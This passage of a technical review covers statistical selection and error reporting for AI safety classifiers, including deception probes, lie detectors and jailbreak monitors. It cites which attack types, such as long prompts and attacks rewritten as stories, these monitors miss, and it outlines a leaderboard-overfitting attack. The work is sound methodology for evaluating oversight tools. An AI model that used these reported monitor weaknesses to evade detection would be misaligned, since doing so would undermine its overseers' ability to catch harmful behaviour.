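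Other choices in building a probe can matter even more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes on validation data. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training dataset, and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. A team that trained hundreds of probes on one pair of instructions would therefore have missed most of the variation in performance. The comparison covered only three layers, so layers could matter more over a wider range.

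### Where the Gemini selection met the theorem's conditions

The choice among a design's 100 seeds met two of the conditions, because the seeds did not depend on each other's validation results and the loss, a weighted average of error rates, was bounded. If we ignore that each probe's threshold was tuned on the same data, the Hoeffding bound for separate samples, with weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses, limits the expected regret in validation loss to about 1.6 points. This is a weak guarantee, since the best designs have a test loss of about 2.5%.

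By design, the test data came from a different distribution than the validation data. The bound therefore limits regret on data like the validation data but does not limit the test loss.

Independence is also doubtful in parts of the test data. The 17,108 jailbreaks are variations on the test set's 918 short attack prompts, so the measured miss rate on jailbreaks is less certain than the count suggests. This does not affect the choice of seed, because the validation data contained no jailbreaks.

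Kramár and colleagues changed their loss once during the project, raising the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the first probes missed too many attacks. Under the old weights, the probe with attention over the whole prompt had a test loss of 0.94%, better than the 1.32% of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier, even though the probe missed 92% of long attacks. Under the new weights, the probe's loss was 3.53% and Gemini's was 2.04%. The change was sensible and the paper reports both sets of results, but a theorem that assumes a loss fixed in advance does not cover it.

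### What the gap to the best seed can mean

On average, the chosen seed's test loss was 1.4 points higher than the lowest test loss of any seed. This gap overstates the regret, because the lowest loss is partly due to luck on the test data.

For the probe with sliding windows, luck could explain the whole gap of 0.4 points. The sampling error of its test loss is about 0.2 points, mostly because it flagged 10 of 812 harmless long prompts, and these 10 flags add about 0.5 points to the loss. If all 100 seeds were equally good and made independent mistakes, the luckiest seed's test loss would be about 0.5 points below the average. Real seeds share many mistakes, so the effect of luck is probably smaller, but there is little evidence here that validation picked a poor seed.

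The 1.7-point gap for attention over the whole prompt is much too large to be sampling noise. The chosen seed missed 88% of the long attacks, which added 1.5 points to its loss. The validation data contained no long prompts, so handling them well did not improve a seed's validation score. The chosen seed may have been close to optimal for short prompts.

A team that keeps every seed's test predictions can remove the luck from this comparison by picking the best seed on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other half. Any remaining gap comes from noise in the validation scores or from the difference between the validation and test distributions.

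The chosen seeds behaved very differently on long prompts, as the error rates below show.

| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Window attention with 20 heads, scored by maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.5% |
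| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes a short attack, while taking the maximum gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. Another maximum-based design flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of long ones. When Kramár and colleagues trained a whole-prompt attention probe on long prompts too, it missed 1.3% of long attacks and its test loss fell to 2.4%, but training took 22 times the resources. The sliding-window probe also missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

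### Ties among the best designs

Kramár and colleagues compared probe designs by repeatedly resampling each design's seeds, choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, and comparing the test losses of the chosen seeds. The sliding-window probe beat the probe with attention over the whole prompt in more than 99.6% of the repetitions, and both linear probes in all of them. It beat a design found by automated search in 51% and a variant of itself scored by maximum in 48%, so the comparison doesn't show which of these top three is best.

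This procedure varies the seeds but keeps the test data fixed, so it leaves out the sampling error of the test loss. That error cannot plausibly explain the advantage over the linear probes, but it makes the ranking at the top even less certain. The variant scored by maximum had the lower test loss, 2.50% against 2.64%, but the researchers continued with the sliding-window version because its results varied less across sets of seeds, which is a good reason to prefer one candidate when the losses are this close.

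Trying more candidates did not always help. The researchers wrote eight alternatives to the detection prompt for their language-model classifiers, but none had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original, so they kept the original prompt.

### How automated search used its score

The automatically found design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. It started from a design that uses attention over the whole prompt and generated about 2,500 designs. Each design's score was the largest of several weighted error rates. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on security questions and 4 for misses.

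If the team had fixed 2,500 candidates in advance, the Hoeffding bound would be only 30% higher than for 100. AlphaEvolve instead used the scores of earlier designs to write later ones, and this adaptive reuse breaks a condition of the theorem. Kramár and colleagues believe much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds. The final designs also improved less on the test data than on the validation data. To reduce the noise, the researchers trained several seeds of each design before scoring it.

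The score also included some long-context data that the main experiment used only for testing. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks, compared with 88% for its starting design, but this improvement was measured partly on the kind of data that guided the search. The researchers doubt that the contamination was significant, because the design also did well on the public datasets with Gemma. On the Gemini test data, its loss was 2.53%, a full percentage point lower than its starting design's and about the same as that of the best human-made designs.

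An error in the score can do more damage than noise. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreak prompts, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring code counted the missing responses as successful attacks.

### Choosing on the test data

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, measured the effect of selecting on test data. Their classifiers for 24 tasks, such as detecting spam or toxic text, are small logical rules that use a few features of a language model's activations. In an earlier version of the analysis, they chose the number of features that gave the highest test accuracy. They later repeated the choice using 100 validation examples per task and published both results. The table gives average test accuracy, in percent, for six of their eight methods.

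| Method | Chosen on test data | Chosen on validation data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five ordinary probes | 84.06 | 83.84 | 0.22 |
| Probe on 16,000 features | 82.60 | 81.66 | 0.94 |
| Rules found by search, up to 5 gates | 81.70 | 80.49 | 1.21 |
| Rules compiled from a classifier, up to 10 gates | 79.57 | 78.17 | 1.40 |
| Rules learned by gradient descent | 79.32 | 78.42 | 0.90 |
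| Rules compiled from a classifier, up to 5 gates | 78.48 | 78.48 | 0.00 |

Test selection and validation selection gave the same order at the top of the table but ordered the last three methods differently, although Spanioli and David write that the order of the methods stayed the same. The method that looked best of those three under test selection came last under validation selection. Differences of about one point are enough to reorder methods with close scores.

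The inflation of up to 1.4 points has two parts. The test-selected accuracy is too high because of the winner's curse, and the validation choice is sometimes worse than the best available one. The second part is probably larger here, because an accuracy near 80% has a standard deviation of 4 points on 100 validation examples but at most 1.3 points on the 18 tasks with more than 1,000 test examples.

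Selecting among the five ordinary probes added little because the leading candidates were about equally good. Picking one for each task on validation data gave an average accuracy of 83.84%. Always using the small neural network would have given 83.82%, and always using logistic regression 83.76%. Selection mainly helped by avoiding the nearest-neighbour classifier, which averaged 75.76%.

Test data can also influence a choice indirectly. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) picks the layer with the highest validation AUC, but only among layers whose test results were statistically significant. This relies on the test data much less than picking the best test score, but it still excludes layers that did badly on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing among 32 layers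 with five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping paired examples in the same fold.

A sound selection procedure can still lead to a poor choice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation to select layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie detectors, but in most evaluations these detectors separated lies from honest answers weakly or hardly at all. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, which were chosen with role-play data. These later layers did much better on some evaluations and much worse on others. The study also reports results for the early layers, so readers can compare them.

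### Selected seeds on fresh data

A robotics study shows how much a selected seed gains on data not used to select it. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, trained a detector that checks a robot's next second or so of movement for hazards such as collisions and dropped objects. They trained three seeds and used 376 examples to choose the seed, the training step and the threshold. They scored the selected detector on a benchmark of 300 questions and on a blind set of 1,352 examples from new scenes.

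Shan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements passed. The selected seed scored 94.5% on the benchmark, where the three seeds averaged 94.2%, and 92.2% on the blind set, where they averaged 92.1%. Six other detectors were trained and selected in the same way. Across all seven, the selected seed was on average 0.1 points better than the three-seed mean on the blind set, and for two detectors it was worse.

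Selecting among three seeds that differ by about half a point gains little. The selected thresholds varied more. For an earlier version of the detector, they were 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10 for the three seeds, so a threshold tuned for one seed could be a poor choice for another.

On four kinds of task absent from training, the detector's balanced accuracy fell to 75.9%. The other six detectors also did worse, but all seven ranked in the same order as on the blind set, so the choice of detector carried over to the new tasks.

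### When the ranking changes

Rankings are not always so stable when the data change. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 networks for each of several prediction tasks in biology and kept every network's test predictions. On the molecular tasks, including those where the test molecules differed from the training molecules, the rank correlation between validation and test loss was between 0.44 and 0.77. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10, so validation loss was almost no help in predicting which network would do best.

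In the second protein task, the networks were trained only on the less fit half of the variants and tested only on fitter ones. The network chosen by validation had a squared error of 22.92 on average, compared with 20.58 for the network that did best on the test data. Luck in picking the best network on the test data is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with new data splits and new networks, the best networks were consistently about four times as wide as the chosen ones and used about twice the learning rate.

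Probes that differ only in their random seed can also perform differently on new kinds of data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that this variation grew as the test data differed more from the training data. For one probe tested on a different kind of task, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A team that expects new kinds of data should compare seeds on several datasets that resemble them, because a ranking from one dataset may be mostly chance.

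## Reporting the error rate of the selected classifier

A selected classifier's held-out score is too low on average, by the sum of the expected regret and the expected margin. A team that wants to publish an error rate therefore needs new data or a correction. In the earlier example, 200 candidates each miss 10% of harmful conversations, and the winner typically misses about 3 of the team's 100. The ordinary 95% upper bound for 3 misses in 100 is 7.6%, which is below the true rate of 10%.

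### A fresh test set

The most straightforward remedy is a second set of labelled conversations that played no part in training, setting thresholds or selection. The team fixes the winner and its threshold, then scores that one classifier on the new set, once. Its choice cannot have depended on noise in the new data, so the standard binomial calculation is valid. If the classifier misses $x$ of $n$ harmful conversations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of $p$ that solves

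$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

If a classifier misses none of $n$ harmful conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. For 300 conversations, that is about 1%. The winner in the example would miss about 30 of the 300, so its upper bound would be about 13%.

The 1% bound for zero misses assumes that the 300 conversations are independent. If they are 30 attacks in ten wordings each, and results for two wordings of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 55 independent conversations, and the bound rises to about 5.3%. The bound also applies only to the classifier that the team tested. If the team retrains the winner on data that includes the fresh conversations, it gets a new classifier and has no unused data left to test it on.

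### One bound for all 200 candidates

Without fresh data, the team can compute an upper bound on the error rate of each of the 200 candidates and report the bound for the selected classifier. To keep the chance that any bound fails to at most 5%, the team divides 5% by 200 and allows each bound a failure probability of 0.025%. The selected classifier's bound then holds with at least 95% probability, however the team chose the classifier.

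Zero misses in 300 harmful conversations now give

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{200}\right)^{1/300} \approx 2.7\%,$$

and bringing the bound down to 1% takes 826 conversations instead of 299. For the winner with 3 misses in 100, the simultaneous bound is 14%, which does cover the true rate of 10%.

This method needs no assumption about how similar the candidates are, but its intervals can be wider than necessary. A hundred seeds of one probe count as a hundred candidates even if they nearly always agree, and candidates that never had a chance of winning count too. Zrnic and Fithian make the second criticism of several earlier intervals for winners, whose width does not depend on how obvious the winner is. Their method focuses on the winner and its close competitors, and still gives usable intervals for the runners-up.

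### Repeating the selection inside cross-validation

A team with little data can instead estimate how well its whole selection procedure performs. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Run the complete selection on the remaining data, including any inner cross-validation.
3. Score the winner on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the results.

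Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested whether this is necessary by using artificial gene-expression data in which the two classes did not differ. No classifier can do better than chance on such data, but one whose settings were chosen for the lowest cross-validated error appears to. For example, the best of 200 classifiers that guess at random would show an error rate of about 29% on 40 examples. Varma and Simon proposed the nested procedure as an almost unbiased alternative. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone had already described the same procedure under another name, and Varma and Simon's contribution was to show how large the bias can be in practice.

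With 200 recipes and ten folds in each loop, nested cross-validation takes about 20,000 training runs, ten times as many as ordinary cross-validation. Candidates that are already trained need no retraining, so the team just picks the best one on 90 of its harmful conversations, scores it on the other 10, and repeats this for each tenth of the data. For the 200 equal candidates, the average error rate comes out at the true 10%, because the team never scores a winner on the conversations it used to choose it.

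*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns against reporting only the best of 124 results. But it does not recommend nested cross-validation as a standard remedy when the choice is between whole methods, because it takes more computation and the averaged error rate is hard to interpret when different folds pick different methods. For example, if seven folds select a probe and three select a guard model, the average is not the error rate of either one.

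Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show two problems that arise even without selection. For linear regression, the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error of models trained on many other datasets than to the error of the model trained on the data at hand. The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. In difficult cases these intervals missed the true value two to three times as often as they should. Bates and colleagues correct the width with a procedure that they also call nested cross-validation, but it is meant to measure the uncertainty of the estimate, whereas Varma and Simon's is meant to remove the bias from selection.

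### Conditioning on the win

Economists have developed confidence intervals that account for the winner having been selected for its high score. The motivating example in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) is a policy maker who picks the job-training programme with the best estimated effect on earnings. The paper's conditional interval consists of the possible true values that would make the winner's score unsurprising, given that it won.

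Suppose the scores are independent and normal with standard error $s$, the winner has error rate $x$, and the runner-up has $c$. Given that the winner's score is below $c$, its distribution is a normal distribution cut off at $c$. For a true error rate $\mu$, the probability of a score as low as the one observed is

$$P(X \le x \mid X \le c) = \frac{\Phi\big((x-\mu)/s\big)}{\Phi\big((c-\mu)/s\big)},$$

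where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The value of $\mu$ that makes this one half is the corrected estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low. The value that makes it 5% is the 95% upper bound.

The result depends heavily on the runner-up. The winner in the table has a measured error rate of 3.7% on 2,000 conversations, with a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, as in the example of 200 candidates that each have a true error rate of 5%.

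| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional upper bound | Simultaneous upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 5.3% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

When one classifier is clearly the best, the correction is almost zero, so the upper bound stays close to the ordinary 4.5%. When the runner-up is close, the estimate is reasonable, but the upper bound is twice the simultaneous one. Close runners-up are common in a library of similar classifiers.

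*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains intuitively when conditioning helps. Suppose a team wants to show that its winner misses fewer than 5% of harmful conversations, and computes a p-value for each candidate against that limit. With 200 candidates and a 5% error allowance, the simultaneous method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.00025. The conditional method requires it to be below 0.05 times the second smallest. A winner with a p-value of 0.001 fails the simultaneous test. It passes the conditional test if the second smallest p-value is 0.5, but not if it is 0.002. Conditioning can therefore help only when some of the other candidates are clearly worse than the limit.

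Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid that avoids extremely wide intervals. It first computes simultaneous intervals with a small part of the error allowance, such as a tenth, and then applies the conditional method while excluding values outside those intervals. In the example with the close runner-up, the upper bound could not exceed about 5.7%. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid gives up the guarantee for each particular winner and keeps only an average guarantee over all possible winners.

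Simulations do not show which of these intervals is best. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* found that the hybrid was narrower on average, in every setting tested, than an alternative from *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), also by Zrnic and Fithian. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* reports that the hybrid's width varies a lot across datasets and grows with the number of candidates. It also found that conditional methods can give short intervals with too little coverage when the data are not normal, although coverage improves with more data.

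Miss rates are difficult because they come from a few yes-or-no outcomes. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid was too cautious with normal data but covered the true value too rarely with small binary samples. Their sample-splitting interval, which relied on a t-distribution, also covered it too rarely with those samples. The exact binomial bound on a fresh set avoids this problem. For binary data, Berman and colleagues suggest a different interval, based on empirical likelihood. The method first tests whether the leading candidates are too close to separate and, if so, applies a stricter critical value. Its coverage stayed close to 95% in their binary simulations, but like other methods with a preliminary test, it has no guarantee that holds uniformly when gaps between candidates are close to zero.

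### Resampling the selection

Bootstrap corrections repeat the selection on resampled data, which takes little compute because it reuses the candidates' existing results. Tsamardinos and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, start from a table of predictions with one row for each example and one column for each candidate. Their method draws rows with replacement, finds the best candidate on the drawn rows, and scores it on the rows left out. The average score over many draws is the corrected estimate. The method works for any performance measure, including AUC, and its estimates had less bias and variance than those from nested cross-validation in their tests.

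For the 200 equal candidates this again gives 10% on average, because each winner is scored on rows that were not used to select it. When candidates differ, the estimate is slightly pessimistic, because each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which makes selection less reliable than the team's own. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that resamples whole folds, though with ten folds there are only ten units to draw from.

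Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the winning score itself, for leaderboards that rank language models by their average score on $N$ tasks. They draw $m$ tasks with replacement, where $m$ is smaller than $N$, and keep all the models' results on a task together. In each of $B$ such resamples they find the winner $w_b$ and subtract its score on the full data, $\hat\tau_{w_b}$, from its score in the resample, $\hat\tau^{(b)}_{w_b}$. The average difference, rescaled to the size of the full dataset, is the estimated inflation:

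$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\hat\tau^{(b)}_{w_b} - \hat\tau_{w_b}\Big).$$

They subtract $\hat b$ from the top score. For an error rate the signs are reversed, and the team adds the correction.

An ordinary bootstrap, with $m = N$, corrects too little when candidates are tied. Tied candidates have equal true scores, but their measured scores differ by chance. In the resamples, these differences act like real ones, which helps the original winner win again. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the chance differences have less effect on which candidate wins, and the factor $\sqrt{m/N}$ scales down the extra noise.

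A short calculation shows how much this helps. For equal candidates with independent normal errors, a measured score has variance $\sigma^2/N$ and the resampling adds $\sigma^2/m$. Only the part of the winner's lead that comes from resampling enters $\hat b$, and after rescaling this recovers a share

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m/N}}$$

of the true inflation. With $m = N$ the share is 71%. Xu and colleagues use $m = N^{0.9}$, which is 935 for 2,000 conversations and gives 83%. The winner that showed 3.7% instead of 5% would thus be corrected to about 4.6% by the ordinary bootstrap and 4.8% by theirs. Their proof that the main part of the bias disappears requires $m/N$ to go to zero, and at these sample sizes it is still about one half.

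Their own simulation, modelled on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, gives similar shares. The table shows the average error left in the winner's score and the error's typical size (root mean squared error), both in percentage points.

| Correction | Average error left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinking scores toward a common distribution | 1.10 | 1.75 |
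| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with $m = N^{0.9}$ | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits, rescaled | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The corrections differ much more in how much bias they remove than in how much typical error remains. Most of that error is sampling noise, so a team that reports a corrected score still needs an interval around it.

Xu and colleagues applied their correction to the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. The correction ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks), and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. It can be small even on a small benchmark. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, which has 114 tasks and a clear leader, it was 0.18 points.

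In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 systems were tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those improvements were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Thirteen systems were too close to the lead for the benchmark's 500 tasks to separate them.

To check the correction on real data, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The effect varied by benchmark. The correction left 3.22 of the original 7.83 points of error on the instruction-following tasks, and it turned an error of 4.35 points into an overcorrection of 1.59 on the airline part of Tau2-Bench.

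Overcorrection is most likely when the winner really is better. In an example where two models solve 50% and 60% of 500 tasks, the true inflation is under 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points. Reducing the resample size $m$ to $N^{0.6}$ raised the average correction to 0.82 points. The exponent also affects results on real benchmarks. For the top position on SWE-bench Verified, the correction rises from 1.12 points to 1.91 as the exponent falls from 0.9 to 0.4 (the 0.9 points above is an average over the two tied positions). Xu and colleagues consider the corrections stable over this range, while Berman and colleagues found the same kind of bootstrap sensitive to $m$ in small experiments. A team should at least fix the exponent before it sees the scores.

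The correction can depend on whether related tasks are resampled together. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling all the tasks from a software repository together hardly changed it. On the telecom tasks, resampling each of three problem categories as a whole raised it from 0.18 points to 1.05. A team whose harmful conversations come from a few attack families should resample whole families.

### When an outsider does not know the number of candidates

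All these methods require knowing which candidates were compared, but a customer or regulator usually sees only the winner. Suppose a vendor reports that its classifier caught all 300 harmful conversations in a test, but does not say how many versions it tried on them. An outsider can still use the simultaneous bound to calculate the largest number of versions the vendor could have tried for a claimed miss rate to hold with 95% confidence. That number is 465 for a claimed miss rate below 3%, 21 for one below 2%, and 1 for one below 1%.

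Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, develop this idea for claims that one company's model beats another's. They assume that the company privately scored $k$ variants and submitted the best. The published lead, divided by its standard error, is $z$. The hypothesis to reject is that none of the variants is truly better than the competitor. The worst case under this hypothesis is that all of them are exactly as good as the competitor, and the probability of a lead of at least $z$ is then

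$$p_k(z) = E\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right], \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}.$$

The standard normal variable $H$ represents the luck that all the variants share. Two variants' scores have correlation $\rho_w$, and a variant's score has correlation $\rho_b$ with the competitor's. Given $H$, the variants' scores are independent, so the $k$-th power is the probability that none of them reaches $z$.

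An auditor can estimate $\rho_b$ from published results but not $\rho_w$, because the losing variants are secret. Yang and Chen therefore draw a *sensitivity curve*, which shows the largest $k$ that keeps $p_k(z)$ at or below 5% for each assumed value of $\rho_w$. The assumed value must be a lower bound on the correlation between every pair of variants, not an average, because a family of near-copies with one very different member has a high average correlation, yet that member gives the company another real chance at a lucky score.

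Similar variants inflate the best score less than independent ones do. Yang and Chen use 27 variants as their reference because Meta privately tested that many versions of Llama 4 on another leaderboard before one release. With $\rho_b = 0.5$, similarity has the following effect.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
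| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Without any selection, a lead of 1.645 standard errors is enough. Dividing the error allowance by 27 requires 2.90.

The correlation has to be computed on the score used for ranking. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was about 0.90 across all test questions pooled but only 0.46 for the ranked score. That score gave equal weight to a benchmark of 14,042 questions and one of 1,319, and the smaller one produced 91% of the sampling variance. A team that weights the miss rate and false-alarm rate equally has a similar problem, since its 100 harmful conversations contribute most of the noise. High agreement between probes on the 1,900 harmless ones is then weak evidence of how much selection inflates the result. The correlation also depends on what is assumed to be randomly sampled. When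 Yang and Chen treated the larger benchmark's 57 subjects as the random sample instead of its questions, the correlation of the ranked score rose to 0.92.

They then examined 394 claims that a model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than another provider's model ranked near it. For 391 of them, the lead was not statistically significant even without correcting for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to have similar scores, and these 391 rankings may still be right. Hidden selection was rarely the main problem, because the test sets were already too small to separate the models.

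Hidden selection could matter for the three remaining claims. The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants, the claim that it leads holds only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the estimated quantities. Nobody outside the company can check those correlations. On the newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors held up after all the adjustments, assuming 27 variants and a correlation of 0.56.

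### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a published error rate only with some knowledge of how the team arrived at it. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and for a record showing that the developer fixed the set before getting any feedback from the benchmark. They add that a declared number does not prove the developer followed that protocol. For a safety classifier, a useful report would contain:

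- the number of candidates scored on the selection data, including those dropped along the way, and what varied between them (seeds, layers, prompts, thresholds);
- the loss used for selection and the date on which the team fixed it;
- the counts behind each error rate, such as 3 misses in 100, together with the number of independent attack families;
- whether the reported score comes from the selection data or a fresh set, and how often anyone had used that set before;
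- the method behind the interval, and any setting it needs, such as the resample size.

A good summary can be short: "We chose among 200 candidates using 100 harmful conversations, and the winner missed 3 of them. It missed 27 of 300 fresh, unrelated harmful conversations, so its miss rate is at most 12.2% with 95% confidence." Publishing the full table of each candidate's right and wrong answers would be better still, because others could then measure the correlations and rerun the corrections. None of these corrections covers candidates that the team revised after seeing earlier results on the same data.

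### Data for choosing and data for reporting

Setting aside conversations to estimate the selected classifier's error rate leaves fewer for selecting it. For the two candidates with error rates of 4% and 5%, selecting on 1,000 conversations instead of 2,000 raises the chance of picking the worse one from 6% to 14%, and the expected regret from 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points.

If the selected classifier makes no mistakes, a fairly small fresh set gives a tighter bound on its error rate than the simultaneous method. The simultaneous bound is about $\ln(20K)/n$ when all $n$ harmful conversations are used for both selection and reporting. Reserving a share $f$ of them for reporting gives a bound of about $\ln(20)/(fn)$, which is tighter when $f > \ln 20/\ln(20K)$.

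| Candidates | Share of harmful conversations at which the bounds are equal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 36% |
| 20,000 | 23% |

When many independent candidates are about equally good, however, the simultaneous bound is tighter than a bound from a fresh test set. With 200 such candidates, the winner's score is typically 2.7 standard errors below its true error rate. The simultaneous bound adds 3.5 standard errors, so it ends up only about 0.7 above the true rate. A fresh set of the same size would give a bound about 1.6 standard errors above the true rate, and the team would have to label twice as many conversations. Probes that differ only in their seed share much of their sampling error, so the winner's score is closer to its true error rate. The simultaneous bound then adds more than necessary, which makes a fresh set the better choice for such a library.

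A team can also test a few finalists on the fresh set instead of one winner, which lets it correct a poor first choice but loosens the error bound. If a classifier misses none of 300 harmful conversations, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.0% when it is the only one tested, and 1.5% when it is one of five finalists and the bounds must hold for all five at once.

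## Reusing the held-out set after results have been seen

*Adaptive reuse* means scoring new candidates on held-out data when earlier results on that data helped shape them. For example, a team might average the five probes that scored best, then score the average on the same data. AlphaEvolve reused data this way throughout its search for Gemini probes. The guarantees for a fixed library do not cover such candidates, because an early step in the proof of those guarantees fails.

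That proof first applies Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate $\psi$ separately, which requires the $n$ losses to be independent draws with mean $R(\psi)$. This condition holds if the team fixed $\psi$ before looking at the held-out data. If the team built $\psi$ from earlier results on the same conversations, every loss depends on the whole held-out set through $\psi$, and the average loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of $R(\psi)$. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe the general problem that a method can be reliable for every input fixed in advance and still fail when its input comes from earlier analyses of the same data.

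### A majority vote of random guessers

Suppose a team has 2,000 items, half of them harmful, and 200 classifiers that label each item by tossing a coin. The team scores every classifier on these items and flips all the answers of any classifier that is right less than half the time. Then it combines the 200 classifiers by majority vote and scores the vote on the same items.

After flipping, each guesser is right on at least half of the items, and on about 50.9% on average. The extra 0.9 points are due to chance, but the majority vote combines them across 200 guessers. On any one item, the number of right votes minus wrong votes has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so the majority is right with a probability of about 60%. On new items, it is right half the time.

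In general, with $K$ guessers and $n$ items, the vote's measured accuracy is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and the second form holds when $K$ is much smaller than $n$. The best single guesser's lead grows only like $\sqrt{\log K/n}$, as the theory for fixed libraries predicts. The table gives measured accuracies on 2,000 items. The true accuracy is always 50%.

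| Guessers | Best single guesser | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52% | 53% |
| 200 | 53% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 54% | 79% |

Keeping inflation at 3 points takes far more data for the vote than for the best guesser. With 200 guessers, it takes about 22,500 items for the vote and 2,100 for the best guesser. With 2,000 guessers, it takes about 225,000 items for the vote and 3,300 for the best guesser.

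Only one of the 201 candidates in this example depends on the held-out data, but it breaks both guarantees. For a fixed library of 201, the expected optimism is at most 3.6 points, while the vote's is 10. The regret bound fails too. If the library also contained a real classifier with 55% accuracy, the vote would almost always beat it on the held-out set, and the team would lose 5 points of true accuracy, more than the 3.6 the bound allows.

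The bound becomes valid again if $K$ is the number of candidates the procedure could have produced. There are $2^{200}$ ways to flip 200 guessers, and each gives a different vote, so $K = 2^{200}$ and $\ln K$ is 139. The ceiling on the optimism then rises to 18.6 points, which is above the observed 10. The theory of the ensemble super learner counts weightings for the same reason.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse a version of this vote as an attack on machine learning competition leaderboards. Their attacker drops the guessers that score below half instead of flipping them, which would give about 57% in the example. They prove that the inflation still grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{K/n}$, even when every score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or 2.2 points here. The competition platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimals, which is too fine to prevent the attack.

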